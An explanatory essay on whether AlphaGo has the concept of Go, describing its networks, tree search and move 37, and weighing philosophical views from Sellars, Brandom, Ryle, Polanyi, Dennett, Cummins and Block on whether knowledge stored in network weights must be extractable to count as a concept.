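# Does AlphaGo have the concept of Go? Knowledge in network weights and the demand that it be extractable

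## AlphaGo, its weights and the extractability criterion

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. Google's London subsidiary DeepMind built it, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game without records of human play and then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

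Programs like AlphaGo store their knowledge of Go in the weights of artificial neural networks, millions of numbers that determine how a network turns a board position into an output. Training produced this knowledge by adjusting the weights bit by bit, and nobody wrote it down. A Go player who printed out the weights would learn nothing from them, and neither the program nor the engineers who trained it can describe what they contain. People disagree about whether such a program has the concept of Go, or of anything in Go. Much of the disagreement is about whether a concept must be something that its owner, or somebody else, can extract and use.

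### The game

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once they are down. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes its stones off the board. At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins.

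Judging whether a group is alive takes skill, unlike counting its liberties. A living group is one that the opponent cannot capture however well they play, usually because it encloses two separate empty points and the opponent cannot fill both. A dead group is one that its owner cannot save, even if it still has several liberties. Life and death therefore depend on how the game could continue, and beginners often misjudge them.

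### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) uses estimates of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves, too many for any program to play out. AlphaGo used one neural network to search mainly the promising moves and another to estimate who was winning without always playing to the end of the game.

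Given a position, the policy network output a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs, adjusting the weights to make the move the human played more probable. On positions held back from training, its top choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The network had roughly 3.9 million weights, calculated from the layer sizes in the paper.

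The team then made a copy of this network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, strengthening the moves that had led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. But the original worked better inside the full program, presumably because human players consider a wider range of good moves. The team mainly used the copy to generate games for training the second network.

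AlphaGo's value network output a single number, the expected result of the game. When it was first trained on complete human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on positions from those games but 0.37 on new ones, because the weights had stored the outcomes of particular games. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. What the network had learned now carried over to positions outside its training data, which a record of past games could not do.

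Tree search put the two networks to work. It is a procedure that plays out possible continuations before the program commits to a move. Each simulated line starts from the current position and at every step follows the move with the highest sum Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. The bonus u steers the search towards moves it has neglected:

u = c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

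Here P is the policy network's probability for the move and c is a constant. When the line reaches a position new to the search, the program averages the value network's output with the result of a rollout, a very fast and crude playing-out of the rest of the game. It then uses this average to update Q for every move along the line. When time runs out, the program plays the move the search has visited most.

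Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), an announcement for general readers, calls AlphaGo's search "much more human-like" than earlier methods. It compares AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined thousands of times more positions and scored them with a function that its programmers had written by hand, so they knew what they had put into it. AlphaGo's programmers had no comparable list of what its networks contained, although they did supply some Go knowledge. The networks' inputs included the number of liberties each group had and whether a ladder (a long chasing sequence that ends in capture) would succeed.

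### One network and no human games

AlphaGo Zero dropped even these aids. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described a single network that took in the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. From these it produced both move probabilities **p** and a value *v*. Its weights started out random.

Training ran in a loop. The program played itself, using 1,600 simulations of tree search for each move and no rollouts. The search yielded its own move probabilities, **π**, according to how often it had visited each move, and these were usually much better than the network's raw **p**. The finished game yielded a result *z*, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then changed the weights to reduce

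(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights, θ, small. The improved network then guided the next round of search. So the network could later supply, without calculating any continuations, what the search had to calculate at an earlier stage.

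After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero could beat the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and Schrittwieser's team credited the program with "a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", including life and death, capturing races, influence and territory. Three hours into training, it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death. It learned ladders, which are among the first things people are taught, much later.

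All of this evidence comes from the program's games, in which the researchers recognised the concepts much as a teacher would with a pupil. It is reasonable evidence of skill, but it leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to "dead group". There is also some reason to doubt that what the program learned closely matches human concepts. A network of the same design, trained on human games, predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, yet AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. The team took this as a hint that AlphaGo Zero's strategy might differ in kind from the human one.

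### How much of the strength lies in the weights

Both teams also rated their programs with parts removed. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Parts in use | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine | Search and rollouts, neither network | 1,457 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | Policy network, no search | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | Search and both networks, no rollouts | 2,177 |
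| AlphaGo, one machine | Everything | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | Everything | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Network, no search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Everything | 5,185 |

The two sets of ratings come from separate tournaments, but comparing them is fairly safe because the program that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,140 in one and 3,144 in the other. Fan Hui was rated 2,908.

In the first AlphaGo, neither the policy network nor the search was very strong on its own. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing its most probable move without looking ahead, came within 90 Elo points of the program that had beaten a professional five games to none using 176 graphics processors. The weights alone can therefore support professional-level play, but in this case superhuman play also required search. Search added 2,130 points, enough that the bare network would almost never beat the full program.

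The network is a strong player by itself, but the play that astonished professionals came from the network and the search together. A researcher who examines the network to find out what AlphaGo "knows" is therefore studying only part of the system that produced that play.

### Move 37

The most famous case is from the second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016. On move 37 (counting both players' moves), AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit, placing a stone diagonally against an opposing one to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that some players suspected the operator of a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits the move with the victory,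 though the professional An Younggil thought Lee's reply exquisite and saw control of the game change hands several times afterwards.

In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui says AlphaGo calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose the move. This probability came from the policy network, which was trained to predict human moves, so it doesn't measure how good the move was. Because the probability was so low, the search was unlikely to try the move early. But the bonus for a neglected move grows with the total number of visits, so a long search can eventually try even a one-in-10,000 move. If the positions that follow score well, the search visits the move more often.

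The team could also have listed, for this or any other move, the value network's estimate, the average rollout result, the share of simulations and the continuation predicted by the search. The 2016 paper gives these figures for a position from an informal game against Fan Hui.

AlphaGo's developers could not say what made the position after move 37 score well. Marc Lanctot, who had worked on AlphaGo and was watching in DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that everyone in the room knew something unexpected had happened and that many of them could not explain it. Lucas Baker, a colleague who knew both Go and the program well, was narrating the match. He paused, then tried to work out why the move might make sense. The group, which included people who had built the program, spent the next hour or two studying the board as any spectator would and, in Lanctot's words, "discussing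 and rationalizing" AlphaGo's plan.

Bailey, an outside commentator, infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the program must have learned the move's value during self-play, and adds that another run of the same training might never have explored such moves. The inference is plausible, since the policy network had learned from human games to give the move a very low probability. It is not conclusive, because every evaluation also used rollouts, whose fast move-picker had learned from human games. Even if Bailey is right about where the value came from, that doesn't show which features of the position it depended on.

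In May 2017, Google DeepMind announced a tool that would offer players "an insight into how the program thinks" (Google DeepMind 2017). The version released that December showed winning rates for about 6,000 openings. Players could look up which opening the program favoured and by how much, but they had to work out the reasons themselves.

Human players cannot always explain their moves either. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, remarks in the Google Arts & Culture piece that top players often explain a move by saying it "felt right". Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which guides what people do even though they cannot put it into words. Unlike AlphaGo, which cannot put anything into words, a professional can usually still say a good deal about the groups and liberties around such a move.

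### What "extractable" might mean

The extractability criterion is one way to settle whether AlphaGo has the concept of Go, of a living group, or of whatever made move 37 good. Under this criterion, knowledge counts as a concept only if it can be extracted from the system in usable form.

The criterion has at least three readings. A concept might have to be *statable*, meaning that the system can put it into words. AlphaGo fails that test because its only outputs are moves and numbers. A concept might instead have to be *readable*, meaning that researchers can find it in the network, for instance in the activations, the numbers that the internal layers compute for a given position. Whether AlphaGo-like networks pass this test is an empirical question. Or a concept might have to be *teachable*, meaning that people can learn it and use it in their own play. A concept could be readable without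 being teachable if researchers located a pattern that no player managed to learn. Players might also pick up something from examples that no researcher has located.

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan opened an online discussion with a challenge to know everything the best Go program knows. In 2021, one participant in that discussion proposed that knowing X means having a mental model that matches reality fairly well and from which X can be "fairly easily extracted".

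The criterion needs the words "fairly easily" because the rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, and a computer with unlimited time could extract it by trying all 10^360 sequences. Without some limit on effort, anyone who had read the rules would count as knowing perfect Go. The same participant also wanted the model to have some flexibility and generality. A training program that contains the rules and applies them mechanically would not count as knowing Go, just as a sorting algorithm does not "know" how to sort. The trained network would count, and it would know things about Go roughly as a dog knows things about running.

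A dog knows how to run but can't explain it, so this definition cannot require that whoever has the knowledge be able to state it. But the definition doesn't specify who must be able to extract the knowledge, and whether AlphaGo knows something depends on that. AlphaGo's own search can get a promising move from the policy network in about three milliseconds, so if the search counts as the extractor, the program clearly knows which moves are promising. No output of AlphaGo reports that a group is dead, however, so someone would have to examine the network to find that out, and a researcher with the right tools might easily find what a Go professional never could.

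Four views of what it takes to have a concept have serious support. On the most demanding view, a concept is something its owner can state in words and use to give reasons, so AlphaGo has none. Others hold that having the concept of Go consists only in playing well across the full range of board positions, whether or not anyone can extract the concept. A third group identifies a concept with an internal state that represents some feature of the game and guides play, so the question is one for researchers who can examine and alter the network. A fourth group requires that people be able to learn the concept from the machine, so whatever lay behind move 37 would count only once a human player had grasped it.

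## The view that a concept must be statable in words

In 2017 the *Guardian* reported that AlphaGo Zero had derived thousands of years of human Go knowledge in three days. REINS's *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a short post from a research project at Utrecht University, objects that this knowledge is "entirely implicit". Unlike people, AlphaGo cannot discuss what it knows about Go, write it down or argue over it, and the post concludes that it "has no idea how it does it".

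The post also claims that people can get the knowledge out of the machine only by playing against it. That was too strong even in 2017, because DeepMind's engineers could also read off the program's evaluations and expected continuations, though these contain no reasons.

Park (2022), in *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, quotes a similar complaint from Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, who study what players can learn from Go programs. They write that a program cannot explain its moves beyond estimating the probability of winning and possibly the score. For a pupil to learn from a teacher, the teacher has to know more and be able to explain it, and the pupil has to be able to follow the explanation. Go programs know more than any pupil but cannot explain what they know, so their users are shown moves without the reasons for them.

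AlphaGo can't explain its moves, which makes it a poor teacher. A Go master who has taken a vow of silence is a poor teacher too, but nobody would say that the master has no concept of a dead group. Anyone who concludes that AlphaGo lacks the concept because it can't explain itself needs a reason to think that concepts depend on words. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom offer one.

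### Labels and descriptions

Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, imagines a wand with a light that goes on whenever it points at something "grivey". Its owner tries it out and discovers that doorknobs and cats are grivey, while window shades and dogs are not. The owner can soon apply the word without error but still has no idea what it means to call a cat grivey, because nothing follows from calling it that.

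Brandom contrasts this with coloured stickers on boxes in an attic. At first, someone clearing the attic learns from the stickers only that boxes with the same colour have something in common. Once the owner explains that red means throw away, green means keep and yellow means sort further, the stickers describe the boxes. For Brandom, a classification is a description if it has consequences and only a label if it doesn't, and having a concept means knowing both when to apply it and what follows from applying it.

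A parrot that squawks "That's red" at red things is only a reliable detector, because it does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet" or as ruling out "green". In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says the same of a thermostat, and even of a lump of iron, which sorts its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others.

Brandom took the idea from Sellars, whose essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956) adds a demand about justification. Suppose someone says "This is green". On what Sellars calls the thermometer view, the remark expresses knowledge if the speaker reliably makes it when looking at green things. Sellars thinks the speaker must also know that such remarks are reliable signs of green things in normal conditions. A thermometer may be just as reliable, but only the person reading it can use that reliability to infer anything.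 Sellars holds that when we say somebody knows something, we place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

Neither philosopher asks for a definition. What a concept user needs is a skill, which *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* describes as being able "to tell in practice what is a reason for what". Applied to AlphaGo, the argument goes like this:

1. To apply a concept is to make a claim that can serve as a reason for other claims and may need reasons itself.
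2. Only someone who can tell what supports the claim and what follows from it is making such a claim.
3. This skill consists in mastering the use of words.
4. AlphaGo has no words.
5. So AlphaGo applies no concepts, however reliable its responses are.

### "This group is dead"

A Go player who calls a group dead can usually give reasons, for example that the group has only one enclosed empty point, cannot make another, and is blocked from escaping to the centre. The player also knows that if the group is dead, its owner should stop adding stones to it, the opponent need not play moves to capture it, and at the end of the game its stones come off the board and the area counts for the opponent. If somebody points out a move that saves the group, the player has to withdraw the claim that it is dead, and perhaps also the belief that the opponent is ahead.

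A beginner with a wand that lights up over every dead group and nothing else would identify dead groups better than most amateurs. But if nobody had explained what the light means, the beginner might keep reinforcing those groups or waste moves capturing them.

AlphaGo fits the example less neatly than the parrot does. It has no output for "dead", so it lacks even the beginner's label. But it could hardly play as it does without acting on the consequences of stones being dead, by leaving them alone and treating the area around them as the opponent's. Brandom has to count this as relevant because he allows consequences to be practical, as with the attic stickers, which indicated what to do with the boxes.

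He would not accept the network's training or complexity as enough. A creature that learns to pick out elaborate combinations of features has "compound labels", he says, which become descriptions only when something suitable follows from applying them. He would also insist that the consequences be reasons. One state of AlphaGo causes another, as in a thermostat, whereas a player who calls a group dead makes a commitment that others can challenge.

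Brandom distinguishes two grades of concept use that are more demanding than describing. In the less demanding of the two, a speaker can use a claim in an "if" sentence without asserting it. A player can accept "If this group is dead, White is ahead" without having an opinion on whether the group is dead. AlphaGo's search cannot suppose that the group is dead while leaving open which moves killed it. The search does evaluate positions that have not arisen, which might look like supposition of this kind, but each position is a complete board reached by a sequence of moves.

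Concepts of the highest grade depend on a pattern within a sentence, such as admiring oneself, as opposed to admiring somebody. An example in Go is a group that can save itself by capturing stones that surround it. AlphaGo may well respond correctly to such groups, but by Brandom's standard that would again show only that it can detect them. Since he treats both grades as additions to describing, lacking them would not by itself show that AlphaGo cannot describe.

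### Did DeepMind make its programs harder to explain?

Even if AlphaGo cannot give reasons, onlookers may be able to supply them, and some designs may make this easier than others. Park imagines a suspicious observer who accuses DeepMind of deliberately making this task harder.

Park compares what the original AlphaGo's policy network does to abduction, in which a scientist forms a hypothesis, and what its value network does to inference to the best explanation, in which the scientist chooses between hypotheses. Looking at both networks' outputs can be informative. In a position from a game against Fan Hui, the policy network gave a probability of 60% to a solid move that most players would choose and 35% to an invasion in the corner, while the value network rated the invasion highest. Park infers that merging the two networks made AlphaGo Zero's decisions harder to understand, and that DeepMind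 intended this, since it chose the design deliberately.

Park's argument has ten lines, and he marks four of them as his own assumptions:

- The policy network works like abduction.
- The value network works like inference to the best explanation.
- The division of labour made it possible in principle to make sense of AlphaGo's decisions.
- AlphaGo's successors are much stronger and thereby less explainable.

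Park also concedes that nobody has proved AlphaGo more explainable than its successors. He rejects the accusation because a single network may still do both jobs, though he thinks it has some merit. Merging the networks added about 600 Elo points but slightly reduced the accuracy of move prediction, and he takes the lost accuracy to be a loss of explainability.

This last step is unconvincing. A network can predict moves well without anyone understanding how, and a small drop in accuracy is little evidence of whether people can follow its choices. AlphaGo Zero's policy and value outputs also remain separate, so an observer can make the same comparison as in the Fan Hui game. One of the paper's reviewers added that DeepMind may have intended the merger without intending any loss of explainability. Park includes the objection and admits he cannot answer it.

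### Masters who cannot say why

A more serious problem for this view is that human experts often can't put what they know into words. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used chess to argue that experts act intuitively and seldom deliberate, while competent players depend on analysis. He accepted that masters calculate, but thought that their calculations start from what they see at a glance. If he is right, it is not unusual for a master to find the best move and be unable to explain it, and it would be absurd to conclude that the master has no concepts of chess.

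Montero and Evans replied that even the intuitive part of chess is rational, in the sense that players can justify their moves. Montero also tested how much conscious thought fits into very fast games. In the experiment, described in *How fast can you think?* (Oxford University Press), four strong players had one minute each for an entire game and said aloud whatever came into their minds. They talked almost continuously about their options and their opponents' replies. They had expected the talking to slow them down too much, but they beat slightly weaker opponents and lost to slightly stronger ones, and all four felt that they had played at least as well as usual.

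Four players is a very small sample, and *Chess and the conscious mind* (Montero, 2018) still relies on only two small studies, along with players' own reports and theoretical arguments. A reader also suggested under the post that the players may have been justifying their moves to a listener, which is a different task from reporting how they chose them.

*Intuition in chess* provides larger-scale evidence for intuition. In its test, 63 players, from candidate masters to world-class players, evaluated positions that they saw only briefly, and skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors. When Garry Kasparov played several opponents at once, with less time for each move, his performance fell from a rating of 2,750 to 2,646. The psychologists Gobet and Simon considered this drop slight and took it as a sign that calculation matters little. Others pointed out that it would have moved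 the best player in the world to about 60th place. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), a commentary on the dispute, rejects both sides as too extreme and presents expertise as a combination of intuition and deliberate search, which seems the most sensible reading of the evidence.

However, Sellars and Brandom's view doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute, because they separate how a judgement arises from what gives it its content. They also don't require anyone to recite a rule before acting, a requirement that Gilbert Ryle thought would lead to an endless regress. A player can see at once that a group is dead, without any reasoning, and still be applying a concept if they know what follows from that judgement and what would count against it. Dreyfus's masters therefore still have the concept of a dead group.

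But this reply also implies that if a master plays a move because it "felt right" and cannot give any reason for it even afterwards, then whatever guided the move was not a concept. The master is then no better off than AlphaGo in that respect, and some of the best human play may not be conceptual at all.

### Animals and infants

Animals and infants cannot justify anything in words. Brandom sees "no point in fighting over" the word "concept". He accepts calling labels concepts to include animals, infants or "some relatively complex computer programs", as long as people don't also credit them with everything that comes with descriptive concepts. He adds that children clearly move from labelling to describing at some point, and that nobody yet knows which animals can.

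If children need concepts in order to learn them, it seems unclear how they could start. Sellars answers that a child can pick up the habit of saying "This is green" in the right situations long before the words express knowledge. Later, when the child knows more, they can remember those situations and cite them as evidence that such remarks are reliable. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a similar starting point in Brandom's account, where speakers begin as social creatures with a practical ability to follow norms and hold one another to them.

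This explains how children could come to have concepts, but it doesn't show that language is the only way. Nelson, in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, argues that it isn't, and points out that Sellars later loosened the tie between concepts and language. Nelson's main evidence is that crows and amazon parrots have succeeded at a task in which an animal sees a pair of items and has to choose another pair related in the same way. If the first two items are identical, the right choice is another identical pair, even though its items are different from the first two. Nelson argues that the birds could not have done this by keeping track of particular objects, and must have grasped the relations of sameness and difference.

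Nelson also treats Brandom's own test as one that experimenters could carry out. Whether a parrot infers "coloured" or "not green" from "red" should affect what it does. The objection that real inference is a matter of norms, which no experiment can detect, would imply that two creatures could behave exactly alike while only one of them had reasons. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which one did.

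### The step from reasons to words

If Nelson is right, the argument against AlphaGo is weakest in its claim that the skill of handling reasons consists in mastering words. Sellars and Brandom give good grounds for thinking that a concept requires more than reliable responses, but much weaker grounds for thinking that only a speaker can meet that further requirement. If a crow can show by its choices that it grasps a relation, AlphaGo's inability to put the concept of a dead group into words cannot settle whether it has that concept.

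AlphaGo lacks the important ability to explain why a group is dead, defend that verdict, or give it up in response to an argument. If having a concept means being able to take part in such exchanges, AlphaGo has no concepts, and no further experiment is needed. But that is a narrow use of the phrase, and it would make the answer depend on an ability that DeepMind never tried to build. Adding the ability to talk would not be enough either, since a language model can comment fluently on a move even when the comment has no connection to how the move was chosen.

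The demand for consequences is more useful, because it applies to systems with and without words. For AlphaGo, it means asking whether treating a group as dead properly affects how the program treats the group's neighbours, the surrounding territory and the score. Its games suggest that it does, but a large collection of separate habits could produce many of the same moves.

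## The view that skilled play is enough

On another view, this worry about separate habits is the only one that matters. A player who handles dead groups correctly wherever they come up, and would do so in positions nobody has tried yet, has the concept of a dead group. Nobody has to extract the concept first by putting it into words, examining the network or taking lessons from it. If that is right, AlphaGo's games are direct evidence about its concepts.

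### Ryle's regress

The case for this view owes most to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who attacked the idea that people act intelligently only when they first consider a rule and then follow it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick. The opponent can recite them all but may still play badly, because he may not think of the right maxim when he needs it or may not see how it applies.

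The trouble is general, as Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949):

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player has to pick the one relevant maxim out of thousands and then fit it to this particular position.
3. So the player must first consider a further rule, about which rules to consider and how to apply them.
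4. The same goes for that rule, and for the next, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so they must sometimes do so without consulting a rule first. Ryle's example is a boy learning chess. At first he goes over the rules in his head, but soon he follows them without thinking, and in time he may forget how to state them. Another boy might learn by watching games, without ever hearing a rule. Ryle says that both know how to play, because they make permitted moves, avoid forbidden ones and protest when an opponent cheats, and that a boy who could only recite the rules would not know how to play.

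AlphaGo Zero is a little like the second boy, except that its programmers supplied the rules. It then learned to play well through practice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out that the regress argument concerns internal acts of considering truths, so it doesn't count against the view that an unspoken state of grasping those truths separates intelligent from unintelligent people. Ryle therefore gives AlphaGo's defenders a reply to anyone who demands that it consult rules, but that reply doesn't show that AlphaGo has any concepts.

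### Luck, drill and skill

Ryle also needs a way to tell skill from luck. He describes a drunkard who happens to make the one chess move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators attribute the move to luck if most of his other moves break the rules or have nothing to do with the position. They also consider whether he would repeat the move in the same situation, applaud it if another player made it, and be able to explain it.

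AlphaGo could not have explained move 37. But for Ryle, no single test decides whether someone knows how to do something, and a varied collection of performances is usually enough to show it. The rest of AlphaGo's play makes it reasonable to call move 37 skilful. If AlphaGo had played it among hundreds of senseless moves, people would have dismissed it as luck.

Understanding should show in more than one kind of behavior. If a skater says the ice will hold but keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle, we doubt that he believes it. Similarly, leaving certain stones alone is only one sign that a Go player understands that they are dead. The player should also count the surrounding area as the opponent's, and should react if a careless move gives the stones a chance to live. Someone who suspects that AlphaGo has only separate habits can look for positions in which those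 habits would give different answers from the concept.

Ryle might still have refused to call AlphaGo intelligent. He says that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs flawlessly, but we give the credit to the people responsible for them. It is harder to credit the people responsible for AlphaGo, because they could not have found its moves themselves, and they spent an hour or two puzzling over one of them.

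He also says that someone exercising a skill, unlike someone acting from habit, "is still learning". AlphaGo learned during training, but its weights stayed fixed when it played. Although its search can abandon a move that turns out badly in simulation, the program, unlike a human professional, doesn't learn from one game to the next unless engineers resume the training. This seems a poor reason to deny AlphaGo the concept of a dead group, though, since a retired master who has stopped improving still has it.

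### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi (1962) writes in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Cyclists keep their balance without knowing how, and some have an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. In one experiment that Polanyi cites, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came just before an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones.

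Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without attending to them. Attending to the parts can spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Researchers may work out how cyclists balance, but cyclists could balance before anyone studied them. If the same holds for AlphaGo, extracting its knowledge would reveal something it already had.

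Polanyi, however, describes people who are in some way aware, sometimes unconsciously, of the parts they rely on, and he gives no reason to think that a network is aware of anything. His examples show that someone can know something without being able to tell it, but they can't show that AlphaGo has such knowledge.

According to *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024), artificial intelligence researchers ran into the same inability in the 1970s, when they tried to build programs from the rules that human experts followed and the experts often could not state them. The paper credits deep neural networks with Ryle's kind of practical knowledge, which we can check by having them perform, but says they generally lack "knowledge with a rationale", which is knowledge that a theory explains and limits. For example, ancient peoples had seen day turn to night within 24 hours on every day of their history,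 but they would have been wrong to expect this in the far north. Astronomy explains both the rule and the exception. A program that has only practised has no comparable theory to show where its skill will fail.

Ryle thought that one can always state the reasons why a skilled person succeeds, in principle if not in practice. So he would probably have expected researchers to be able to explain AlphaGo's play eventually. But for him this possibility follows from the skill, so AlphaGo could count as knowing how to play before anyone had explained its play.

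### The queen that comes out early

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further than Ryle in crediting machines. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, he says that explaining Garry Kasparov's chess by "intuition" only means that Kasparov doesn't know how his good moves come to him. In Dennett's most discussed example, the designer of a chess program told him of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early".

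The designer is entitled to say this because it predicts how the program will play. As Chandler explains in *On Being Inexplicit* (2000), Dennett denies that a belief or desire has to be an internal state that helps to cause behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that without such a state, attributing a belief or desire explains nothing. Prediction alone also seems too weak a test, since we could predict the orbits of the planets by saying that they believe Kepler's laws.

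Chandler tries to exclude the planets by appealing to functions. A system tacitly desires an outcome if its behaviour has the function of bringing that outcome about, and the motion of a planet has no function. Chandler concludes that the chess program wants its queen out. The account fits the chess program badly, because early queen moves look like an unintended defect. It fits AlphaGo better. Training strengthened whatever helped to win games, so treating dead groups as dead plausibly has a function in AlphaGo's play.

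Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks how the information about the queen could be in the program if nothing in the program represents it. He sets aside as uninteresting the possibility that the program generates the goal "deploy the queen" during play, and describes three others.

A program's knowledge could lie in the order in which it does things. A repair program that checks the capacitors only after the power supply passes its test has the information that the power supply works, even if it never records this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its least valuable pieces first and go on to the next piece whenever it finds no sufficiently aggressive move. Few moves are aggressive enough early in the game, so it would soon reach the queen.

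The information could also lie partly in the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy" lead to a particular house only when followed on the correct streets. Similarly, a program's poor tactics might let good opponents force it to bring out its queen early to protect its knights. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out early would then really be the opponent's goal.

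Finally, the program might contain an instruction to bring out the queen early and execute it without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. The programmer believed that the queen should come out early, but in Cummins's view the program has no such belief, because a belief has to be available as a premise in reasoning and evidence has to be able to count against it.

If Cummins is right, AlphaGo carries out whatever is only in its weights but doesn't know it. Chandler reports a common feeling that connection weights can't count as explicit representations because the system can't use them in further reasoning. Whether the network's activations contain a better candidate for knowledge is a separate question that its play can't settle directly.

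Someone who thinks skilled play is enough can accept Cummins's analysis and use it to sharpen the test. The designer's remark predicts only one habit, which could easily disappear. If bad tactics caused it, the program wouldn't bring its queen out early against weak opponents. Saying that AlphaGo has the concept of a dead group predicts many different moves against every kind of opponent, and that prediction fails if the skill depends on some accident of the situation.

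### A table that plays perfectly

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that even behaviour that showed no weakness in any situation would not be enough to make a system intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on how the system produces its behaviour. He considers the most generous behavioural definition he can find, on which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this definition by looking up its answers. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next remark.

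The machine would talk like an intelligent person, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the programmers. Block does not require machines to think as we do. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but turned out to process information very differently.

Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many entries. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino calculate that 50 words from a vocabulary of only 1,024 can form 2^500 sequences. They reduce this to 2^498 because much of any English text is predictable, but the redundancy they assume should bring it down to about 2^125. That is still around 4 × 10^37 entries.

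For a small enough part of chess, however, such a table exists. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made one for the ending in which a king and queen play against a king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always win, but it may take many moves. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Retrograde Analysis* describes the method, which works backwards from positions whose result is known:

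1. Mark every position in which the side with the rook is checkmated or has lost the rook for nothing.
2. Mark every position in which the side with the queen can move to a marked position.
3. Mark every position in which the side with the rook is to move and all its moves lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there is nothing left to mark.

If the computer also records the round in which it marked each position, a player can always choose the quickest win or the longest defence. Four pieces on 64 squares give about 16.8 million arrangements. *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980) reduces this to about two million, since rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. Counting each arrangement twice, once for each side to move, gives about four million, the size that van Emden and Vellino report for Thompson's table.

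At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen against the table's defence and repeatedly failed. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes the same thing happening to strong players at a tournament in New Jersey, including Walter Browne, who won the US championship several times. The masters in Toronto wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but they could get no explanation from the program or from Thompson. Donald Michie, who reported the event, concluded that the table contained no ideas or concepts.

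The table does seem to have no concept of the ending, because its entries are unconnected and not because it can't explain its moves. If someone corrupted the entry for one position, the program would play the neighbouring positions as well as before. Thompson's computer did all the reasoning about how one position leads to another while it was filling in the table.

A defender of skilled play might answer that the table isn't very skilled. It has no move if someone adds a pawn to the board, whereas a person who understands pins and checks in this ending can use them in others. *Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a related reply to Block, that it is the conversation machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, that shows its lack of intelligence. The reply works well against Thompson's table but would be much less convincing against a table for the whole of chess, though such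 a table would need about 10^50 entries.

### Positions and weights

Storing every position is even less feasible for Go. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Roughly one in a hundred is legal, which leaves about 10^170. AlphaGo's policy network had about 3.9 million weights, so there are more than 10^163 legal positions for each weight.

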